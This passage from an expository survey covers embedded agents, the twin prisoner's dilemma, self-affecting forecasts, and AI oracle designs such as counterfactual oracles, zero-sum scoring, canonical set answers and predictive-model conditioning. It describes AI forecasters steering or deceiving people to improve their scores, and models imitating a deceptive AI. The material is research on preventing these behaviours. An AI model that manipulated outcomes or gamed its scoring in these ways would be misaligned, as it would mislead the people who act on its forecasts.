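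Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by dividing the credence in a combination by what it would be if the two parts were independent. For two cautious programs, the ratio is 0.45/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1.8, or about 0.85 bits. Compared with independent beliefs, linked beliefs lower the guaranteed limit on total prediction loss by that amount when both programs are cautious, and raise it by about 2.3 bits when they differ. Linked beliefs never predict worse than independent ones when averaged over the agent's own prior. That doesn't show that the prior is right, since an agent that expects similarity will also expect to benefit from assuming it.

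The agent chooses its actions by evidential decision theory (EDT). Meulemans and colleagues prefer this to causal decision theory (CDT) partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation, and partly because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. A causal decision theorist will not accept the first reason, because she considers that kind of cooperation irrational.

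An ideal agent of this kind plans its whole future without using its forecast of its own actions. A simpler version compares only its immediate options and relies on that forecast for everything later. Both have credences about their present action, which contradicts the strong thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Both need these credences to update.

### When its forecasts converge

The main convergence theorem applies the grain-of-truth result to the agent as well as its environment. If the agent gives positive weight to the actual universe, its forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The agent therefore comes to correctly predict its own behaviour and that of any similar agents that are predicting it.

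The theorem needs a second assumption, called a grain of uncertainty, to cover agents that choose by these forecasts. The agent must give some positive probability to every finite history, so that conditioning on an available action never means dividing zero by zero. This is easy to satisfy by giving some probability to a universe in which everything, including the agent's behaviour, is random.

The grain of truth is much harder to guarantee because the actual universe depends on the agent's prior. Changing the prior may change how the agent acts, and therefore the universe it has to predict. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can solve this problem too. They also prove that a different kind of oracle exists, which answers questions about ρ itself, such as whether the next bit will be 1 with probability above 0.6. This oracle doesn't have to assign arbitrary outputs to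 programs that never finish. However, every agent that uses it must have the same prior and can ask only a limited number of questions before each action, which rules out planning over an unlimited future.

The theorem on forecasts leads to a new account of the equilibria such agents reach when they play against each other. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs match everything that actually happens. An agent may believe that its action is linked to what the others do at the same moment. An embedded equilibrium also requires all the agents to share one rule for inferring what an unexpected action would imply about the others. In a Nash equilibrium, the rule is always that the others would not change what they do.

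Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with both grains eventually come as close as we like to a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees all past moves and knows their own payoffs. If the agents also share the same prior, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium. The theorems guarantee that this happens in finite time but do not bound how long it takes.

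### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Neither can see or affect the other's choice. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs to the agent:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Let c be the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate. Under CDT, c is the same whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c, which is always better by 1. Under EDT, an agent that is certain its copy will choose as it does expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

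Real agents may only suspect that they face a copy. Let s be the agent's credence that the other player follows exactly the same policy. If it doesn't, the agent thinks it will cooperate with probability c, independently of what the agent does. Then

$$V(\text{cooperate}) = 2s + 2(1-s)c \qquad\qquad V(\text{defect}) = s + (1-s)(1+2c)$$

Cooperating is better by 2s − 1, so the agent cooperates as soon as s is above one half, whatever the value of c.

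Meulemans and colleagues work through a case in which two identical agents learn this by playing. The agents care only about the payoff in the current round, so neither cooperates in the hope of a later reward. Suppose each starts with s = 0.2. Suppose an unrelated policy, facing a player who always defects, would defect in all of the first one, two, three or four rounds with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.16, respectively. Since the agents are identical, they always make the same move. Each match is more likely if they share a policy than if they don't, so s rises.

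| Rounds played | Credence in same policy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.80 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 1.53 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.36 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.29 | 1.18 | Cooperate |

After three rounds of matching defections, the agents trust each other enough to cooperate, and they keep cooperating. An impostor that imitated them for three rounds and then defected would get 3, and its victim would get 0. But the victim would then know that their policies differ, and would defect from then on.

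The result depends on the prior. If s starts at 0.2 and at least a quarter of unrelated policies would defect forever against a defector, s never rises above one half and the two identical agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a high starting value, because a universe with two copies of one program takes about half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different programs of that length. They prove that algorithmic probability always links agents to their surroundings to some degree, and that the link can be arbitrarily strong for some combinations. This doesn't show that the link is strong enough for any particular pair of agents to cooperate.

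An agent can also reach mutual cooperation without thinking of itself as part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent that takes seriously the hypothesis that its environment copies each of its moves. It makes the same forecasts as the embedded agent and also cooperates, but it thinks its own move causes the other player's. Experience in the game can't correct this mistake, since the other player's move always matches. The embedded agent gets the causal structure right, and it can point to shared origins to explain why it takes the link between the moves seriously. Both agents earn the same payoff, so the advantage of embedded agency here is that it justifies the cooperation.

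### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

Once both twins always cooperate, each can be certain of what will happen, but to choose rationally it must also have a belief about what would happen if it defected. Meulemans and colleagues obtain this belief by giving defection a tiny probability ε and letting ε shrink to zero. The result depends on which combination of moves gets the ε:

| Probability 1 − ε | Probability ε | Value of defecting | Best choice |
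|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both defect | 1 | Cooperate |
| Both cooperate | Agent defects, twin cooperates | 3 | Defect |

Both rows predict the same history in the limit, in which the twins cooperate every time. Cooperation is worth 2 in both rows but is the better choice in only one. Because the agent never defects, its experience can't determine which row is right. The grain of uncertainty ensures that the agent has a conditional credence for every action but doesn't make those credences accurate.

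Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents are also unsure how rewards work, any set of deterministic policies in any environment can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent that always takes five dollars instead of ten may believe that taking the ten would be a catastrophe. Its choice is rational given this belief, and it correctly predicts everything that happens to it, so it never learns that the belief is false. The same result holds for subjective Nash equilibria, so the problem isn't limited to agents that include themselves in their forecasts.

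A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't reliably prevent such beliefs, because simplicity depends on the choice of universal computer. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which an agent with a grain of truth plans a fixed number of steps ahead, relies on its self-forecast after that, and never settles on the policy that is best by its own beliefs. The counterexample also applies to Self-AIXI, and it violates a condition that Self-AIXI's inventors had conjectured would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Agents that plan further and further ahead avoid this failure but can still have false beliefs about actions they never take.

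Exploration would test those beliefs, but Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt methods such as Thompson sampling to embedded agents. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows one difficulty. Suppose both twins normally defect, but each picks a move at random in 2 per cent of rounds, using its own random numbers. Each then cooperates in 1 per cent of rounds, and when it does, its twin almost always defects. Cooperating therefore earns an average of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and defecting earns 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, so twins that learn from these averages go on defecting. If they drew their random numbers from a shared source, they would always explore together and make the same move. Cooperating would then earn 2 and defecting 1, and they would switch to cooperation.

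## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Drivers can make the bridge program's forecast wrong, much as the contrarian program does, though without meaning to. If the bridge program announces a probability p of a jam, drivers react, and the chance of a jam becomes f(p), which may be quite different from p.

The function f summarizes how readers respond. If nobody reads the forecast, f has the same value for every p. If f rises with p, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling, as when depositors read that a bank is likely to fail and withdraw their money. If f falls as p rises, the forecast is partly self-defeating, as when drivers avoid a road because a traffic jam is forecast there. A forecast p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct after people have read it.

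### When a public forecast can be correct

Morgenstern thought this kind of influence made accurate economic forecasts impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied that a correct public forecast exists whenever f is continuous. Continuity here means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

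Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's argument as a drawing. The horizontal axis of a square shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability, both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. The graph of f runs from the left edge to the right edge and stays inside the square, and it can be drawn without lifting the pencil. It starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) can't be above 1. It must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

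The argument fails if f is not continuous. Suppose every driver uses the same navigation app, which sends them to another bridge whenever the forecast is 0.5 or higher. The chance of a jam is 0.2 if the app diverts them and 0.8 if it doesn't. A forecast below 0.5 is therefore too low by more than 0.3, and a forecast of 0.5 or above is too high by at least 0.3, so no announced forecast is correct. If the drivers instead switch at different thresholds, spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, f falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 over that range, and a forecast of 0.5 is correct.

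*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics, including Henshel, consider it unrealistic to assume that people react continuously, and conclude that the theorem rarely applies. The objection seems strongest where one official or app reacts for everybody, and weaker for a large crowd whose members have different thresholds. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) raises the further difficulty that, in markets, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved.

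A forecaster can partly overcome a jump by randomizing, as the reflective oracle did with the contrarian program. Suppose the bridge program tosses a coin each morning and announces either 0.49 or 0.51. The average forecast is 0.5 and jams occur on half of all days, so an auditor who rounds forecasts to the nearest ten per cent finds nothing wrong. If the auditor separates the two forecasts, however, jams occur on 80 per cent of the 0.49 days and 20 per cent of the 0.51 days. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a program can learn randomized forecasts that pass a wide range of such tests, however abruptly people react. With suitable algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. The guarantee covers only the tests the designers choose, and drivers who read "0.49" on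 a given morning may reasonably feel misled.

There can also be too many correct forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and its readers are the depositors. The chance of a run is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts matches the probability it produces, but the one at 0.6 is unstable. A forecast of 0.5 produces a probability of 0.476, and a newspaper that keeps correcting its figure to match will end up at 0.1. A forecast of 0.7 produces 0.718, and the same corrections lead to 0.9. An accurate forecast can therefore leave the bank probably safe or probably doomed, and the facts about the bank don't determine which.

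### When the correct forecast gets the worst score

Proper scoring rules reward honest reports only if the report doesn't affect the outcome. A simpler bank shows what can happen when it does. Suppose that a forecast of p makes the chance of a run

$$f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

The only fixed point is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Under Brier's rule, the forecaster's expected penalty is

$$f(p)(1-p)^2 + \big(1-f(p)\big)p^2 = \big(p-f(p)\big)^2 + f(p)\big(1-f(p)\big)$$

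The first term on the right measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when a run has an even chance. A forecaster normally can't change the second term, but here the forecast changes both.

| Forecast p | Actual chance f(p) | Penalty for being wrong | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
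| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast receives the highest penalty. A forecaster who wants a good score will announce either that a run is impossible, although she knows the chance will then be 20 per cent, or that a run is certain, although she knows the chance will then be 80 per cent. The two announcements score equally well, so her score gives her no reason to prefer the first, which would probably save the bank.

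Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster can predict well either by learning how the world behaves under present conditions or by steering it towards conditions that are easier to predict. Steering matters here because making a run either unlikely or very likely improves the forecaster's expected score by more than a false report lowers it. Perdomo proves that the conflict can be as bad in general as in this example. A forecaster can pass every calibration test and still have the largest expected squared error of any available forecaster, when each is scored on the outcomes its own forecasts would produce. Records can't reveal the problem, because if a newspaper says 0.5 every week, runs will happen in about half of the weeks.

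### How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth

The symmetry of the last example is unusual, but the dishonesty isn't. At a fixed point, the rate at which the Brier penalty changes as the forecaster raises her report is

$$f'(p)\,(1-2p)$$

where f′(p) is the slope of f. If this isn't zero, she can lower her penalty by moving slightly up or down. A fixed point between 0 and 1 can therefore be her best report only if the forecast has no influence at that exact point, or if the fixed point is exactly one half. Even one half can be the worst report, as the table shows.

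Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general versions of this. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every fixed point strictly between the extremes, there is a response function f that has only that fixed point, yet a different report scores better. This can happen even when f has a slope below 1, meaning that a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the actual probability. They also show that if f is chosen at random in a suitably smooth way, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes.

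The error is limited when the influence is weak. For two outcomes and Brier's rule, their bound implies

$$|p - f(p)| \;\leq\; \text{(steepest slope of } f) \times \left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

If f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, the fixed point is 0.7. The best-scoring report is 0.85, which makes the true probability 0.745. Its penalty is 0.201, compared with 0.21 for the honest report of 0.7. The error is 0.105, which equals the bound of 0.3 × 0.35 in this case. The forecaster has exaggerated in the direction that makes the event more predictable.

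A different scoring rule can help when there are only two outcomes. For any known limit on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a proper rule that keeps the error as small as we like. However, the stakes under this rule vary enormously. An error might cost an expert millions of dollars when the true probability is near two thirds but a few cents when it is near one half. They prove that every rule that keeps the error this small has a similar defect. An AI system that learned from such a rule might become careless about probabilities where little was at stake. The rule still favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point when there are several. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function within a given slope limit.

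Their simulations suggest that the errors are large enough to matter. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts over five outcomes, and 948 of the calculations finished in time. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring report and the probabilities it produced had a mean of 0.10 and a median of 0.076. The position of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the forecaster's influence did. The simulations assume linear reactions and a forecaster who knows exactly how people will respond, so the figures don't estimate how large a real forecaster's errors would be.

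### Training that does lead to a fixed point

The forecaster who announces 0 considers what would happen after each possible announcement, then picks the announcement with the best expected score. A forecaster who takes the outcome's probability as given and tries only to match it behaves differently.

Suppose the newspaper starts by announcing 0.9 in the simpler bank case. Bank runs then occur with a frequency of 0.74, so the newspaper retrains on those records and announces 0.74. The frequency falls to 0.644, then to about 0.586, and the gap from 0.5 shrinks by 40 per cent each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general theorem that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the model affects the data weakly enough and the penalty function is sufficiently well behaved. A model is stable if no alternative does better on the data that the model's own use produces.

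Oesterheld and colleagues show that several other procedures also end at or near fixed points under suitable conditions. One is to adjust the forecast gradually in the direction that would improve its score if the outcome's probability stayed the same. Another is no-regret learning, in which a forecaster's average score comes to match that of the best alternative judged on the same outcomes. A third is a prediction market made up of small traders, who can hardly move the price and so have little reason to try to influence the outcome.

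Under all of these procedures, circumstances determine which fixed point the forecaster reaches. In the bank with three fixed points, a newspaper that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the forecaster doesn't select the result to serve any goal. The drawback is that the bank's depositors may face disaster because of the figure the newspaper happened to print first. Where no fixed point exists, retraining cannot converge. In the navigation app example, a bridge program that copies yesterday's frequency announces 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.8 again, and is wrong every time.

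### When a private belief affects its own truth

A public forecaster can announce 0 without believing it. But a belief can also change the facts even if no one announces it, and then an agent can't keep an accurate opinion in private while giving a false report.

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a woman, Emily, who walks through a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Suppose ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Emily wants only to have accurate credences about all eleven children, and she measures inaccuracy by the sum of her Brier penalties.

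If she believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten children has an even chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is then one half, which carries an expected penalty of 0.25 per child, so her expected total is 2.5. If she manages to become certain that there is no child in front of her, she incurs a penalty of 1 for that mistake. But all ten children will then come out, and she can be certain that they will, so her total is only 1. If accuracy is the only goal, it seems she should deny what she sees.

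Oesterheld and colleagues note that Greaves's examples of knowingly false belief involve several propositions, while their own results need only one event. Another 2013 case, by Michael Caie, needs only one claim and its negation, and it challenges the probability axioms. Let φ be the claim "my credence in φ is below 0.5", and suppose the agent always knows her own credences. Then φ is false if her credence in it is 0.5 or more, and true otherwise. The table shows the sum of her Brier penalties for φ and its negation.

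| Credence in φ | Credence in not-φ | φ is | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | True | 1.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | True | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 |

The third row gives the lowest penalty an agent can get while her two credences sum to 1. The last row halves that penalty, but its credences sum to 1.5, so an agent who cares only about accuracy would choose to be incoherent.

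One reply to Greaves's case, which draws on work by Selim Berker, is that accuracy about some propositions can't justify an unreasonable credence in another. Emily's ten accurate credences about the summerhouse don't make it any more reasonable for her to deny that there is a child on the grass. This seems right about Emily, but it doesn't help with Caie's agent, because she becomes correctly certain that φ is false without making her credence in φ any worse.

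Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein answer both cases by arguing that beliefs, unlike actions, are supposed to fit the world rather than change it. We should therefore judge a credence by how well it fits the facts and give it no credit for altering them. If we hold fixed which children come out, denying the visible child only adds a penalty of 1. If we hold fixed whether φ is true, Caie's incoherent agent also does worse than she could. Her credences of 0.5 and 1 give a penalty of 1.25 if φ is true and 0.25 if it is false, while credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would give 1.125 and 0.125.

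But she can't hold φ fixed while she changes her credence in it. If she moves to 0.25, φ becomes true and her penalty is 1.125. This standard also leaves her no coherent credence she can keep. At 0.5 or above, she can see that φ is false and should lower her credence to 0. Below 0.5, she can see that φ is true and should raise it to 1. The bridge program has the same problem when it retrains on yesterday's jams and every driver uses the same app.

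She cannot settle on a credence because she knows her own credences perfectly. If she knew them slightly less precisely, she could stay close to one half and remain coherent, as a logical inductor does with a similar statement.

So accuracy can give Emily a reason to want a false belief, and even to take a pill that would produce it, but it doesn't follow that her evidence supports the belief. She is then like someone who has a good reason to make a false forecast. Caie's case is harder to dismiss because the agent's evidence about φ changes with every credence she tries.

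### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Most proposals for keeping public forecasters honest come from work on AI oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accuracy may gain from giving answers that make people easier to predict. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

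Each time the oracle answers, a random event with a small probability decides whether to hide the answer. If the event occurs, people never see the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The oracle's best answer is therefore

$$E[\text{outcome} \mid \text{nobody reads the answer}]$$

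The oracle is rewarded only when its answer can't affect the outcome, so the ordinary argument for honest reporting applies again. A manipulative answer would take effect only when the oracle has already received a reward of zero, so the oracle has no incentive to influence readers, provided it can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong once people do. Suppose the simpler bank has a 0.3 chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle answers 0.3, and once depositors have read this, the chance is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this kind of forecast with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent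 of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that someone who asks for a forecast in order to use it knows from the start that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. That is a serious objection for an investor who wants to know what a company will earn. It matters less for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, when we ask about future risks we want the answers to be self-negating. A traffic office that wants to prevent jams needs to know what will happen if it doesn't warn anyone, and should be pleased when its warning turns out to be wrong. (The same work proposes a variant in which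 hidden answers occur only in the model that the system uses for planning, so people never have to do without a real one.)

Hiding one answer isn't always enough. If the operators don't see a forecast and ask a second oracle the same question, the first can anticipate this and adjust its answer for the effect of the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, doubt that people would obey such a rule, since people will want the answer and can always rephrase the question. Training is also slow, because the system learns only from the hidden answers. If the operators hide one answer in a hundred, they need a hundred questions to get one training example.

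Rubi and Johannes also describe two companies that each own such an oracle and ask about the same prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its answer but that people will read the other's. If the answers are a and b, then a = f(b) and b = f(a), and in the simpler bank example both answers return to the fixed point of 0.5. With a self-defeating forecast, the oracles may never agree. In the navigation app example, one oracle could answer 0.8 and the other 0.2, and each would be right about a world in which people read only the other's answer.

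In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the oracle's answers are still public, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that people have checked for safety, such as "yes" and "no". This limits the damage that one answer can do, but the oracle can still gain by choosing an answer that becomes correct because the oracle gave it.

### Making forecasters compete

People often use a forecast to choose an action, and the forecast then affects the outcome through that choice. We can try to remove this effect by asking for a separate forecast for each action. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) starts from an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that shows why this isn't enough with a single forecaster.

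A manager can choose between two projects. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. The forecaster knows both probabilities, and the manager scores its forecasts by the logarithmic rule. If the forecaster tells the truth, the manager chooses the first project and the expected score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If it claims that the first project has only a 0.2 chance, the manager chooses the second, where the forecaster's honest 0.25 earns an expected score of about −0.56. The worse project is easier to predict, so the forecaster scores better by lying about the better one. The manager then never tries the first project, so the false forecast is not tested.

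Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and give each its own score minus the average score of the others. If there are two and both tell the truth, each receives zero whichever project the manager picks, because any advantage of an easy project goes to both and cancels, so neither can gain by steering the manager's choice. The manager also needs a rule for disagreements, and one that works is to believe the more favourable forecast for each project. Suppose one forecaster again claims 0.2 for the first project while the other says 0.5. The manager believes the 0.5 and chooses the first project. The liar then scores −0.92 against its rival's −0.69, a loss of about 0.22. If it instead claims a 0.8 chance for the second project, the manager chooses that project and the liar loses about 0.70.

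Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the manager chooses the best action and all forecasters report honestly on that action. They have no reason to lie about the other actions, but may have no strict reason to be accurate about them. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, which suggests that training won't produce it by accident.

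The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover forecasters with different information. Hudson tested zero-sum training only in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. It made the forecasts more accurate and the decisions better, while ordinary training led models to steer the choice.

The list of actions must also be detailed enough. If a professor asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish, the forecaster can still influence which dish he orders. Hudson shows that the number of comparisons between groups of actions need only grow logarithmically with the number of actions, so a long list is manageable. It is harder to list the possible actions of thousands of drivers who each react to a published figure.

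Zero-sum scoring may still help when the forecasts aren't conditional on an action, though Hudson's theorem doesn't cover that case. Suppose two newspapers forecast a run at the simpler bank and depositors respond to the average of the two figures. If one newspaper says 0.5 and the other says p, the second newspaper's Brier penalty exceeds the first's by

$$0.4\,(p-0.5)^2$$

Its best report is therefore 0.5, the same honest forecast that scored worst for a newspaper on its own. This doesn't hold for every response. At the bank with three fixed points, suppose one newspaper says 0.9 and the other says 0. The average is 0.45, so the chance of a run is about 0.41. The newspaper that said 0 gets a penalty of 0.41, while its rival gets 0.48. It wins by pushing the outcome away from its rival's forecast. So forecasters can again have an incentive to steer the outcome when they affect it directly.

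### Reporting a set of values

Heitzig doesn't try to stop forecasts from influencing people, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. He worries that an oracle with several correct answers has to choose one, and a capable system could use that freedom to bring about whatever it prefers.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too. A forecast of 0.1 comes true, and so do forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities and that a fixed rule determine which set. Write f(C) for the probability of success after the oracle reports the set C. A reader may focus on any part of the set and act on that, so he requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that such readings can produce:

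$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \text{ is a part of } C \,\}$$

The subsets include C itself and the empty set, which stands for no answer. There is always a smallest set that meets this condition, and the oracle reports it. The proof doesn't need continuity, because it relies on a larger set having more subsets, which can only add to the possible reactions.

The program can build up the set in steps, starting with the probability of the event when it gives no answer. It adds the probability that results from announcing that value, then the probabilities that result from announcing each subset of the enlarged set, and so on. Suppose that the bridge has a 0.3 chance of a jam without a forecast, and that the navigation app reacts to the midpoint of whatever range it receives. Announcing 0.3 leads to 0.8, and announcing 0.8 leads to 0.2. Announcing any subset of {0.2, 0.3, 0.8} then leads to a probability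 in that set, so the program has a consistent report although no single number is correct.

If the oracle is allowed to report only intervals, the answer is often easier to understand. When f rises smoothly and a range never causes a more extreme reaction than the single values in it, the interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated corrections from there would approach. For the simpler bank, the corrections go from 0.3 to 0.38, 0.428 and so on towards 0.5, so the oracle reports "between 0.3 and 0.5".

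The rule removes the oracle's choice, but its result still favours some outcomes. In Heitzig's model of the startup, the founder has a 0.4 chance without a forecast, and ambiguity moves her chance back towards that figure. The smallest consistent set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with a few scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because repeated correction from 0.4 never reaches them. By the model's formula, a founder who receives this answer has a chance of about 0.22, although a forecast of 0.9 would also have come true. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every fixed point, but its answer is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives her very little information. The designers still have some discretion, because they have to choose between the two versions.

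The oracle also requires estimates of how people would react to sets it never reports. Only the actual report has an observable outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the outcomes of the others.

### What each remedy gives up

The table compares these remedies with retraining, which also leads to honest forecasts where it converges.

| Remedy | Incentive to influence the outcome | Choice among fixed points | What it gives up |
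|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on past outcomes | Removed, if training treats each outcome as given | Depends on the starting forecast | Control over which fixed point results |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Removed, unless related answers reach readers | Doesn't arise for a single oracle | Accuracy about what happens once people read the forecast |
| Zero-sum scoring | Removed for the choice between listed actions | Doesn't arise if the list captures all the influence | Use of a single forecaster, and guaranteed accuracy about untaken actions |
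| Reporting a canonical set | Not removed by the set itself | Settled by a fixed rule | A single number, and sometimes any mention of the better outcome |

Heitzig's rule therefore needs a separate safeguard against steering. He suggests that one program estimate how people would react to each possible report and be scored only on the accuracy of those estimates. A separate search would apply the rule and select the report. The estimating program then does not control what people read, as long as its training never rewards it for the search's result.

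## AI forecasting systems that reason about themselves

Suppose the operators replace the bridge program with a language model, a system that learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. They can start a thousand runs at once from the same prompt, the text the model receives, and no run has a record of the others. Because the operators publish the forecasts, some forecasts end up in the text used to train the next version.

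A system can't determine which of several identical runs it is in, but this doesn't affect its forecast of the traffic at five, because the traffic is the same for every run. The uncertainty matters when the number of runs depends on the outcome. Suppose the usual chance of a jam is 0.4, and nervous staff start ten runs on every day that will end in a jam and one run on any other day. Thirder reasoning gives a jam a probability of 4/(4 + 0.6), or about 0.87, while halfer reasoning leaves it at 0.4. As with Beauty, which figure is more useful depends on how the operators use the forecast.

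Operators can make up for the missing memory by pasting a log of earlier runs into the prompt, so that the model can defer to better-informed runs, as Spohn recommends. But the model receives the log as ordinary text, so it has to judge whether an earlier run really wrote it.

### Inferring where a text comes from

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat a language model as a predictor of what certain "cameras" will show. A camera here is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, from the person who writes a web page to the software that collects it. A prompt is then evidence about its own source, and the model's forecast averages over the possible sources s:

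$$P(\text{next text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{next text} \mid \text{prompt}, s)$$

Suppose the prompt is a bulletin about an overturned lorry on the bridge. The model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the bulletin being real and 0.3 to its being an invented exercise. The probability of a traffic jam is 0.9 if the bulletin is real and the usual 0.4 if it is invented, so the model's forecast is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. Any error in the probability that the bulletin is real therefore carries over into the traffic forecast.

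The model also has to infer the date, since its training text comes from many years in no fixed order. Hubinger and colleagues asked a GPT-3.5 model, which OpenAI had released in 2022, whether various newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues weakly believe the model treated text about the future as fiction.

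If the model concludes that it wrote the prompt itself, it will also conclude that the text continues with whatever it writes next. Every forecast it could make about the continuation would then come true, so accuracy no longer constrains its answer. In the notation for public forecasts, f(p) = p for every p.

A prompt may also contain evidence that another AI wrote it. Someone who saw an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 would have assumed that people had played it, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer. Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write a short essay on the future of AI, and it ended by crediting the essay to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author before the essay began, it gave the name Sophia. The difference suggests that the model inferred from its own prose that an AI had written it, although its later training may simply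 have taught it to call itself an AI.

What worries Hubinger and colleagues is a prompt that makes a deceptive and very capable AI the likeliest author. Let b be the model's credence that such an AI already exists and would produce exactly the text in the prompt, and let q be the probability that the text would exist otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{deceptive AI} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)\,q}$$

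If b is 0.001 and q is 0.01, this is about 9 per cent. If the operators ask for something more impressive, so that q falls to 0.0001, the figure rises to about 91 per cent. The model then mostly forecasts what a deceptive AI would write, even if it is not deceptive itself.

Running many copies of the model can add to the danger. If each run independently has a 1 per cent chance of imitating a dangerous AI, the operators should expect, on average, one bad answer in every hundred runs. But if the model's predictions already fix whether such an AI exists, and only the operators are unsure, then either all the runs are bad or none are.

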